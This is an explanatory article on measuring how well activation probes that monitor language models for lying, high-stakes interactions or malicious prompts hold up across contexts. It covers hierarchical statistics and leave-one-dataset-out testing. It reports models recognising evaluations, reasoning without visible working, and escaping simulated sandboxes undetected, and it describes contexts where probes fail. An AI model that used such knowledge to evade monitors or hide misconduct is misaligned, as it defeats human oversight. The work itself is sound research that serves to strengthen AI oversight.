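# Estimating How Internal Monitors of AI Models Vary Between Contexts

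## What internal monitors do and why their average accuracy is not enough

An internal monitor is a tool that reads a language model's internal activity to detect a behaviour, such as lying. Other monitors read the model's answers, its written reasoning and the commands it issues. Developers hope that internal monitors will catch misconduct that leaves no trace in these outputs. They usually test an internal monitor on a handful of datasets and report its average accuracy. That average is a poor guide to how accurate the monitor will be in an untested setting. Researchers in medicine and psychology, who often run one study at many sites, have long faced the same problem, and their statistical methods also apply to internal monitors.

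### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token. These numbers, called activations, carry rich information about the model's computation, but people can't interpret them in raw form, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. To address this, the researchers train copies of the model to translate activations into sentences. A probe is a much simpler tool, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one behaviour.

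To build a linear probe, researchers collect texts with labels (honest or dishonest, say), run each text through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This total can be written as w·a + b, where w is the list of weights, a is the list of activations and b is the constant. The probe then converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until the bad texts score high and the harmless ones low. The researchers then freeze the weights and score texts not used in training. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a text's score depends on how far along that direction its activations lie.

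McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built probes to detect conversations in which a model's actions or answers could have serious real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o write the training conversations and read the activations at layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The probe must return one score for a conversation of many tokens, so they compared several ways of combining the tokens. Using only the last token did consistently badly. A weighted average over all the tokens, with weights learned in training, did best on their development data. All these designs are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, so a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor with similar performance.

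A steering vector uses the same geometry to change behaviour. Researchers look for a direction v associated with a behaviour, often by subtracting the average activations on texts that do not show it from the average on texts that do. While the model runs, they add a multiple of v to its activations a, which become a + αv. A positive α makes the behaviour more likely and a negative α less likely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

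*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that most tools of both kinds need labelled examples or a dictionary of previously extracted directions. Labelled examples come from particular settings, which is one reason performance varies. A direction that separates bad texts from harmless ones in the training data may partly track their topic, length or vocabulary, and those cues can vanish or reverse elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues had this problem with their first synthetic conversations, in which a few telltale words signalled high stakes. They rewrote the generation procedure and filtered out examples that a simple word-counting classifier could exploit, but cues they did not look for may remain.

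### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

A probe returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Recall is the share of bad cases that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either, so recall means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold by summarising performance across all of them. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

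A monitor can have a high AUROC but only modest recall at a low false-positive rate. McKenzie and colleagues' preferred probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, yet at a false-positive rate of 1% their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. To see how this can happen, suppose that the scores of harmless and bad cases follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.95 then means that the centres of the curves are 2.33 standard deviations apart. The threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases is also 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless centre, so it falls at the centre of the bad cases and recall is 50%.

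A 1% false-positive rate is also not a strict standard when bad cases are rare. If 100 conversations in a million are bad, a monitor with 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 43 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend against using their probes alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They propose using the probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a monitor that needs more compute.

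AUROC can also stay constant while a deployed monitor gets worse. In the bell-curve example, suppose the scores of bad and harmless cases all fall by one standard deviation in a new setting. The ranking of cases is the same, so AUROC is still 0.95, but recall at the old threshold drops from 50% to 16%. If the scores rise by the same amount instead, recall rises to 84% and the false-positive rate goes from 1% to about 9%. A developer who will run the monitor at one fixed threshold therefore needs to know the recall and false-positive rate at that threshold in each setting.

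### Why laboratories want internal monitors now

Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has been tracking how well the conditions this monitoring depends on are holding. Its December 2, 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of these conditions are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

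The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed, at most, problems that would take the student about six minutes. In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. It escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it did try, while earlier models had stayed below 15%. The monitor's performance also depended heavily on the setting, since it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex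 actions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two rough proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. They concluded that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning text as developers scale them up.

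Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same trend as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations. Anthropic already runs some in production, building on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The field is only beginning to quantify how reliable a monitor has to be, and in which settings. AISI's introduction to the subject, *Technical primer* (2026), describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

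### Two monitors with the same average

Suppose a developer has tested two probes, Monitor A and Monitor B, in ten contexts. A context is one setting in which a monitor can run, such as a scenario, a dataset or a deployment. The developer has set the thresholds so that both probes have the same false-positive rate in every context, which leaves only recall to compare. Both catch 80% of bad cases on average, but Monitor A catches 80% in every context, while Monitor B catches 95% in eight contexts and 20% in the other two.

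Now suppose the developer wants to deploy in an eleventh context and knows nothing in advance that distinguishes it from the first ten. The developer can reasonably expect A to have a recall of about 80%. B has roughly a one in five chance of missing four out of every five bad cases, and the developer would get no warning, because a missed case raises no alarm. If the developer can tolerate missing a fifth of bad cases, A is safe to deploy and B is not. B is better in most contexts, and someone who could tell beforehand where it would fail might sensibly use it in the rest, but the example assumes that nobody can.

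Testing on a few datasets makes the wrong choice likely. A developer who picked two of the ten contexts at random would have a 62% chance (8/10 × 7/9) of seeing B score 95% in both, and would then prefer B to A.

### Separating real differences from noise

In practice nobody observes true recall. A developer sees the share of bad cases caught in a finite test set, and that share would differ somewhat with another sample of cases from the same context. A two-level model keeps the two sources of variation apart:

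y_j = μ + u_j + e_j

Here y_j is the recall that the developer measures in context j. The overall mean, μ, is the average true recall across all the contexts in which the monitor might be used. The deviation u_j is the amount by which true recall in context j lies above or below μ, and the between-context standard deviation, τ, is the standard deviation of u_j. The noise from testing on a limited number of cases is e_j. For monitor A, τ is zero. For monitor B, with eight deviations of +15 points and two of −60, τ is 30 points.

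If true recall in a context is p and the test set holds n bad cases, the noise e_j has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The smallest test set that McKenzie and colleagues used, a set of medical dialogues, has 86 conversations, and the largest has 2,984. Half the conversations in each are high-stakes. For a probe with a true recall of 50% on both, the noise would have a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points on the small set and 1.3 on the large one. Two measured recalls can therefore differ by ten points when the true recalls are the same, and some of the spread in any table of results is noise of this kind.

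More cases per context shrink e_j but do not change u_j. Suppose that four in five contexts are like B's good ones and one in five is like B's bad ones, and that a developer samples ten contexts with 50 bad cases in each. The standard error of the average, meaning the typical distance between the measured average and μ, is √((τ² + s²)/10), or 9.6 points, where s² is the average variance of the noise. Labelling a hundred times as many bad cases, 5,000 in each context, reduces the standard error only to 9.5 points. Doubling the number of contexts, with 50 bad cases in each, reduces it to 6.8.

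A developer who ignored the contexts and treated the 500 bad cases as one sample would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points, less than a fifth of the true figure. Published error bars can mislead similarly when readers take them to measure uncertainty about new settings. Those on McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of average test performance come from training each probe three times with different random seeds. They measure how much the result varies with the seed, not how much it would change with six other datasets.

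The model also separates three quantities that people often conflate in validation claims. One is the mean, μ, which measures the monitor's overall performance. It is the right figure for someone who will run the monitor across many contexts and cares only about the total number of bad cases caught, assuming each context supplies about as many. For monitor B the mean recall is 80%, though B does not have 80% recall in any single context.

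A team about to install a monitor in one particular product needs to know the likely result in a context that has not yet been sampled, which is μ + u. Even if the team knew μ exactly, this result would still be uncertain by about τ. The team therefore needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for one new context, rather than a confidence interval for the mean.

The worst case is the monitor's lowest recall in any context. For B it is 20% among the ten contexts tested, but it could be lower in others, since ten contexts can put only a loose bound on the rest. The worst case matters most when a single undetected failure would be very harmful. It also matters when the monitored model, or a person misusing it, can search for contexts where recall is low. Bad cases will then be concentrated in those contexts, and the average over contexts will overstate the share that the monitor catches.

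## Choosing the contexts to test

The mean μ and the between-context standard deviation τ describe a population of contexts, so neither has a definite value until someone decides which contexts belong to that population. A developer should write down this decision before choosing test sets. The claim that a probe detects lying is too broad for any set of tests to represent, because it covers everything that any model might lie about. A narrower claim would be that the probe detects false statements that one version of a model makes to a bank's customers, in English or Spanish, about the bank's products. A developer could sample those contexts, and a reader can see that the claim does not cover code the model writes or the next version of the model.

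Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, after testing probes on ten deception datasets. They recommend that an organisation first define its threat model, meaning the kinds of deception it most needs to catch, and then test on matching scenarios. They note that their own tests do not cover languages other than English, or agents that plan over many steps or use tools.

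The written description of the population also determines whether the statistics apply. A prediction for a new context assumes that it is exchangeable with the tested ones, meaning that nothing known in advance makes one likely to give better results than another. If the new context is in Spanish and all the tests were in English, the developer already knows of a difference that could matter, and a prediction interval based on those tests will not account for it.

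Evaluators cannot sample some populations. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that they have no examples of the case that may matter most, a highly capable misaligned model lying strategically about its goals. Tests on today's models are therefore evidence about a related population, and applying the results to such a model requires an argument that sampling cannot supply. How much this matters depends on how the monitor is used. Moderate accuracy can be enough for a monitor that is one of several auditing tools, but a developer needs far more accuracy to claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors fall well short of that standard.

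### Levels at which contexts differ

Contexts can differ in the wording of a prompt, the scenario, the type of behaviour, the language and the subject model, which is the model that the monitor reads. If the effects of these levels are independent, their variances add up:

τ² = τ²(wording) + τ²(scenario) + τ²(behaviour) + τ²(language) + τ²(model)

A test suite can only measure variance from what it changes between contexts. Ten rewordings of one insider-trading scenario might give a τ close to zero. That would be a fair estimate for an eleventh rewording, but we couldn't use it to predict how the monitor handles sabotage.

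Published results give a rough idea of how much the levels differ. Cooney and colleagues built a probe that reads a model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They trained a version for each of three wordings of the question, which asked whether the model had lied, been honest or been truthful. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest cases that raise no alarm. Guessing scores 0.5. The medians across subject models were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, respectively. Individual models varied more between wordings. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 0.87 when asked whether it had lied and 0.73 when asked whether it had been honest.

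Changing the subject model made a larger difference. Cooney and colleagues trained an older type of probe by the same recipe on each of 31 open-weight models. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The test set had about 5,000 cases, so sampling noise explains very little of this variation. The probes tended to be more accurate on more capable models, so a developer who knows how capable a new model is should not treat it as exchangeable with the rest.

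The type of behaviour can matter even more. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested one linear probe, at one layer of the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, on four kinds of lie. Its AUROC was 0.76 when the model was told to convince a user of something false about itself, 0.64 when the model gave wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, and 0.40 when it concealed that it knew the user's gender. When the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, AUROC was 0.14, so honest answers usually scored higher than lies. The standard deviation of these four figures is 0.27. AUROC and balanced accuracy are different measures, and four datasets is a small sample. Still, a developer who had tested only the first kind of lie would not have found that the scores were reversed for the last.

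There is less evidence on language. Monitor researchers could copy the design of *DEPART* (2026), which analyses the performance of 7 models on about 18 ordinary benchmarks in 54 languages. Because it has results for the same models and benchmarks in many languages, the analysis can give each pairing, such as a model with a language or a benchmark with a language, its own random deviation. It omits a deviation for each combination of all three because there is only one result per combination, so the deviation could not be distinguished from noise. Applied to monitors, this design could show whether a probe does badly in Swahili generally or only on one kind of lie in Swahili.

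Variation between contexts is easy to confuse with variation between ways of building a monitor. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. That is a reason to choose the training instructions carefully, but a frozen probe's training instructions are the same in every context, so they add nothing to τ.

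### Test materials as a sample

Psychologists have argued about this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". He illustrated it with a thought experiment, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells before applying his argument to claims about GPT-4. Two experimenters want to know whether people process nouns more slowly than verbs. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests participants on them. One finds that nouns are slower and the other finds the opposite, and both differences are statistically significant. Each may be right about their own list, but they are wrong to treat the words as a fixed effect, as if any other list would have given the same result, because the words were a random sample.

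If processing times vary from word to word with standard deviation σ, and each list has n nouns and n verbs, the choice of words alone gives the noun-verb difference a variance of 2σ²/n. Testing more participants does not reduce this variance. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only between participants, or only between words, gave false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, which is at least half the time at the usual 5% threshold.

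*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about brain imaging. Most researchers would doubt a study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many compare equally small sets of stimuli. In tests of internal monitors, the labelled cases correspond to the participants, and the contexts correspond to the stimuli.

Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument to all of psychology in *The generalizability crisis*. He argued that psychologists routinely model variation between participants, but few model variation between the stimuli, tasks and research sites that they also mean to generalise over. As a result, he argued, their verbal conclusions have little connection to their statistics. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 38 commentaries, and several of the objections are relevant to monitors.

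Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, reply that nobody can define the set of all the ways to measure a psychological concept, so nobody can sample from it. Yarkoni (2020), answering an earlier review by Lakens, had argued in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)* that a researcher who uses inferential statistics is already generalising from a sample. The objection of Lakens and colleagues is a good one against claims about deception in general, since nobody can list every form that deception might take. It is much weaker against a claim about one product, because the operator can store the product's conversations and draw from them at random.

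*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) raises a different objection. It argues that generalisation depends on a theory of what settings have in common, and that past observations are a poor guide when people's behaviour changes with what they know. Language models also change whenever developers retrain them, so a validation claim should name the model version. A good theory of what a probe detects would be better than any sample, because it could predict failures in settings nobody had tried. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that their probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of the lie, but this theory does not yet reliably predict which datasets a given probe will fail on. Until a theory can do that, developers have to sample contexts. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) is more optimistic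 than Yarkoni about that approach and notes that researchers can already use incremental improvements and the methods of meta-analysis.

### Four ways to find contexts

Most researchers use existing benchmarks, which take little effort to use and let readers compare monitors. But people build benchmarks in contexts where a behaviour is easy to produce and label, and no formula measures how much those contexts differ from a deployment. A benchmark also may not suit a different subject model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) warn in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that another model may respond to the same prompts quite differently, so someone has to check the transcripts again.

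A developer can instead divide the population into strata, such as types of lie, and sample within each one. This guarantees some coverage of rare but important types, but the average must then weight each stratum by its share of the population. If recall is 90% on instructed lies and 40% on concealment, the unweighted average is 65%. If concealment makes up only a tenth of bad cases and instructed lies make up the rest, the monitor actually catches 85% of bad cases. A stratified list can also cover one kind of variation and miss another. The main test set of Cooney and colleagues uses 64 prompts that induce lies, with motives that include pressure, role-play and direct instruction, but all the questions are trivia, so the lies vary very little in subject.

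Language models can write thousands of scenarios, including ones that no benchmark contains. Natarajan and colleagues used one to make a test set for each of 16 types of deception. Many different probes scored highly on several of these types, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent. The probes may instead be responding to telltale words shared by scenarios from a single generator, like those in McKenzie and colleagues' first synthetic conversations. Filtering the cases as McKenzie and colleagues did, and using several generators, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

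Logged deployment traffic is the closest of these sources to the population the claim covers, and a developer can sample it at random. It is very good for estimating the false-positive rate but very poor for estimating recall, because bad cases are so rare. At the earlier rate of 100 bad conversations in a million, a random sample of 10,000 contains one on average, and someone still has to recognise it. A sensible compromise is to measure false positives on the logs and recall on bad cases built inside logged contexts, for example by inducing the behaviour under real system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model).

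### Contexts from the same source

Ten datasets do not always carry ten datasets' worth of information. Suppose that k contexts come in families of m, where a family might share an author, a template or a generator. Let ρ be the correlation between the true performances of two contexts in the same family, or equivalently the share of τ² that lies between families. The average over the k contexts then has a variance, apart from test-set noise, of

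(τ²/k) × (1 + (m−1)ρ)

Independent contexts would give τ²/k. The k contexts are therefore worth only

k / (1 + (m−1)ρ)

independent ones, and this is their effective number. With ρ = 0 it equals k, and with ρ = 1 it equals k/m, the number of families.

Five of the ten datasets in Natarajan and colleagues' suite are subsets of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. If ρ is 0.5, those five are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent contexts. Even if the other five are fully independent, a plain average over all ten is only as precise as an average over five independent contexts, because it gives MASK half the weight. Reducing MASK's weight to a quarter raises the effective number of contexts to 6.7. The other five are probably not independent either, since three come from one benchmark, Liars' Bench, and two from an earlier study of deception probes.

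The right value of ρ is hard to know. Contexts from the same source can give very different results. The baseline probe's AUROC was 0.374 on one MASK subset and 0.842 on another, which suggests that ρ was well below 1 for that probe. ρ may be higher for a different probe, and a suite with three families gives only a crude estimate. A developer can report the effective number for several values of ρ, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and check whether the conclusion still holds at the highest value.

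Contexts can also be dependent because they share a factor that the suite never varies, such as the subject model. Natarajan and colleagues ran all ten comparisons on Gemma 2 9B, so for claims about other subject models, their effective number of contexts is one, and adding datasets would not increase it.

### When the labels are wrong

Measuring recall accurately requires correct labels for the bad cases. Under the usual definition, a statement is a lie only if it is false and the model believes it is false. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open-weight models trained to lie or conceal something, and judged that none came with strong enough evidence of such a belief to support high-confidence claims. For three families, the developers had checked only that the model behaved deceptively. For another three, the checks did not rule out that the model had learned to produce certain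 outputs for certain inputs without holding the belief. The evidence was strongest for the seventh family, which was trained to act on a user's gender while denying knowledge of it. But when Cooney and colleagues gave new tasks to an earlier model of this kind, which should have believed that the user was female, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why the labels are hard to get right. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting on reflex, with no plan to mislead her. A model told to play a secret agent who hides a security breach from the president may be writing fiction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered such a prompt with stage directions about its own posture. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very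 hard to talk Gemini out of the idea. They argue that it may then be sincere when it says it is Qwen. Deciding between these readings takes experiments that vary the prompt and observe how the behaviour changes, and few datasets include any.

Simple factual errors add to the problem. In the Harm Pressure Choice dataset from Liars' Bench, a model counts as lying if it gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it answered correctly in a harmless setting. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the answer key for the Llama-3.3-70B cases, and it flagged as wrong 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checking model also makes mistakes, but the researchers found a comparably high error rate when they spot-checked the underlying questions. Harm Pressure Choice is the largest of the ten datasets in Natarajan and colleagues' suite.

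Errors on this scale can look like variation in the monitor. Suppose a probe catches 80% of real lies and flags 1% of honest answers in every context. In a dataset where 34% of the supposed lies are honest answers, its measured recall would be 0.66 × 80% + 0.34 × 1%, or 53%. A developer would see a drop of 27 points and conclude that τ is large, even though the probe's true recall was still 80%. Adding more cases from the same dataset would narrow the uncertainty around the 53% figure without correcting the error.

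To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that state their hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. The older type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies by the underlying models but only 0.52 on lies by the trained models, so bad labels are unlikely to be the whole reason for weak results on trained liars. The researchers acknowledge that this method of checking has its own bias. Establishing what a model believes is already a kind of lie detection, so the test set can include only lies that some method has caught. Here the method was reading the model's reasoning, which favours monitors that also read it.

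### When the contexts look like tests

Correctly labelled contexts can still differ from deployment in a way that the model detects. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe to measure this in Llama-3.3-70B. They recorded the model's activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was aware of being in an evaluation, and used the average difference as the probe's direction. They then set a threshold using separate test and deployment prompts and applied the probe to four deception datasets. The probe classed 100% of insider-trading prompts as test-like, along with 94.2% of prompts about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), 80.59% of role-play prompts and 37.04% of prompts in a dataset called AI Liar. The researchers suggest that fewer AI Liar prompts were classed as test-like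 because they are short and describe realistic situations.

The probe is itself an imperfect monitor. Its AUROC on the separate collection was 0.816, and the prompts it classed as tests often had more formatting, so it may partly detect layout. It also gave test-like scores to some real users' mathematics questions. But Smith and colleagues reached a similar result by asking four Google models whether they would expect to meet various system prompts in deployment. All except the Gemma model rated most MASK subsets much less plausible than prompts from real users. Because that question may itself prompt suspicion, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the person who wrote each prompt probably had. It very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for real users' prompts.

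If a monitor performs differently when the model classifies a situation as a test, the result in a new deployment context is μ + δ + u, where μ is now the mean over test-like contexts and δ is the shift between tests and deployment. All test-like contexts differ from deployment by the same shift, so δ can't be estimated from the spread between them, and adding more of them only narrows the interval around the wrong value. A developer can check for this by scoring how test-like each context appears and plotting the monitor's recall against that score. A slope would suggest that the tested contexts and the deployment are not exchangeable. A flat line is reassuring only if some of the contexts could pass for real use.

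## Measuring a monitor on contexts it was not built from

After collecting a set of contexts, a developer has to decide which to build the monitor from and which to test it on. Most researchers split the data at random. They pool the cases from every dataset, set aside a fifth, train the probe on the rest and test it on that fifth. In five-fold cross-validation they do this five times, with a different fifth each time, so that every case is tested once. No case is in both the training and the test data of the same split, but almost every test case comes from a dataset that also supplied training cases. The result therefore estimates how well the probe will do on new cases from familiar contexts, whereas someone deploying it in a new context needs to know how well it will do there.

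The distinction matters because each dataset has its own style. If one dataset contains only harmless emails, a probe can score well on it by recognising the email layout. On a random split, this probe looks as good as one that detects malice.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that a probe can do well on a random split and still fail on new datasets. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on random splits. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.4% accurate on a random split but caught only 15.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 7.5% of those in HarmBench, both new to it. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on random splits.

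Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench still flagged 79% of the harmless versions. It flagged only 4% when GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, so it had evidently learned how AdvBench requests are worded.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

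Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. It has four steps:

1. Set aside every case from one dataset.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Score the cases from the dataset set aside and calculate the metric.
4. Put that dataset back and repeat with the next, until each has had its turn.

With K datasets, this gives K probes and K results. Result i is M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the probe trained without it, and M is the metric.

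*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied the method to probes that detect malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails and other material that the model processes). Two of the datasets use the same system prompt and the same kind of attack, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out in turn. The main probe is a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the final token of the user's message.

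Cross-validation on random splits gave an AUROC of 0.996, and leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. The chance that a malicious prompt scores below a harmless one was 22 times as high in the leave-one-dataset-out test (0.088 against 0.004). The datasets' official test sets overestimated performance on unseen datasets about as much as random splits did, with an AUROC of 0.997, because they come from the same sources as the training data. On a dataset called Jayavibhav, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when Fomin left the whole dataset out of training. On SafeGuard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

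Fomin found the same pattern in three other models. Cross-validated AUROC was above 0.99 for all three, and the drop was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

The results for individual datasets are more informative than the totals. The table gives them for Llama-3.1-8B, counting any score above 0.5 as an alarm. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and so give only recall, while five contain only harmless prompts and give only a false-positive rate.

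| Dataset | Contents | Prompts | Malicious | Result when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 100% | Recall 90.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 100% | Recall 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool results | 1,054 | 100% | Recall 98.9% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | Recall 71.4% |
| Mosscap (with Gandalf) | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | Recall 79.4% |
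| Yanismiraoui | Multilingual jailbreaks | 1,034 | 100% | Recall 55.8% |
| 10k Prompts | Varied user prompts | 9,924 | 0% | False-positive rate 7.6% |
| Dolly 15k | Instructions | 10,000 | 0% | False-positive rate 0.4% |
| Enron | Emails | 10,000 | 0% | False-positive rate 17.4% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 9,997 | 0% | False-positive rate 2.0% |
| SoftAge | Prompt-engineering requests | 1,001 | 0% | False-positive rate 4.9% |
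| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | Accuracy 63.1% |
| Deepset | Prompt injections | 546 | 37% | Accuracy 77.7% |
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections | 10,000 | 50% | Accuracy 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play | 5,000 | 40% | Accuracy 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Prompt injections | 8,236 | 30% | Accuracy 96.7% |
| WildJailbreak | Role-play jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | Accuracy 78.6% |

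Recall ranges from 43% to 99%, and the next section estimates this spread formally. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet their recalls are 48 points apart, so the kind of attack does not explain the spread. A good result also does not carry over to another subject model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

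The accuracies in the last six rows are hard to compare because they depend on the share of prompts that should be flagged. A monitor that flagged every prompt would be 95% accurate on BIPIA, where the probe was 63% accurate, and one that flagged nothing would be 70% accurate on SafeGuard.

### Why the results drop

A probe can exploit a dataset's style only if the activations contain information about which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify the dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. For the 11 datasets with a single class, knowing the dataset is enough to know the prompt's class.

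Fomin then tried seven ways to stop the probe from using these cues, and none closed the gap. Training the probe against a classifier trained to identify the dataset raised overall held-out performance by 0.4 points, but the results varied a lot between random seeds. Giving small datasets more weight lowered performance by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the attack categories lowered it by 0.8. Balancing malicious and harmless prompts made almost no difference. Deleting 22 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets gave the best result, a gain of 0.7 points on Gemma.

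The most informative failure came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. Overall performance fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 on average. On individual datasets, performance rose by 21 points on LLMail and fell by 34 on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing them also removes some of the information needed to detect attacks.

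These experiments don't prove that dataset cues cause the gap, and Fomin does not claim that they do. Deleting the 14 most dataset-dependent features on Llama changed AUROC by only 0.1 points. Part of the gap may arise simply because the held-out dataset contains attacks unlike any in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, recall on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, so training on each had helped the probe detect the other's requests. The cause matters little to a developer deciding whether to deploy, since a new context may bring both unfamiliar attacks and an unfamiliar style.

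The size of this last drop also shows that what to leave out depends on the claim being tested. Leaving out one dataset estimates performance on a new dataset of a kind already in the training data. Testing a claim about new kinds of attack requires leaving out whole kinds of attack, and the same applies to the families of related contexts in the previous section. Datasets can also share prompts, and Fomin's audit found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets. All the duplicates were harmless, so the false-positive rates in the table may be a little too low.

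The gap can be small. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors inserted into worked solutions. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the split changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in any of five models, and AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type of error left out of training. But this test was much easier than Fomin's, because the held-out errors came from the same benchmark as the training errors and every split drew its correct solutions from one shared pool.

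### Testing a finished probe

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a different probe for each held-out dataset, so Fomin's 17 results come from 17 probes. A developer would deploy none of them, because the natural choice is a probe trained on all 17 datasets. The results describe the training procedure by estimating how well a probe trained this way on 16 datasets does on a seventeenth. This is the right information for choosing between training procedures.

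It is less suitable for a claim about one particular probe. In the model y_j = μ + u_j + e_j, the deviation u_j now reflects both how hard dataset j is and how much the probe loses when j is missing from its training data. The results are also not independent, since any two of the 17 probes share 15 training datasets.

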